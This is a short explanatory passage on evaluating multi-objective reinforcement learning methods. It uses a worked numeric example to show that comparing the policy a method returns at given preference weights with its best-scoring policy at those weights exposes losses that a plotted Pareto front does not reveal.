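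To test how well a method serves stated weights, a researcher can compare the policy it returns at each weight with the method's highest-scoring policy at that weight. Suppose method P returns its middle policy, (5, 3), at equal weights. The weighted sum is 4, but P's policy at (9, 0) would have scored 4.5. The user loses half a point, yet the front would look the same if P had returned the better policy. If the second reward's scores were twice as large, the middle policy would be the right one to return, scoring 5.5 against 4.5.
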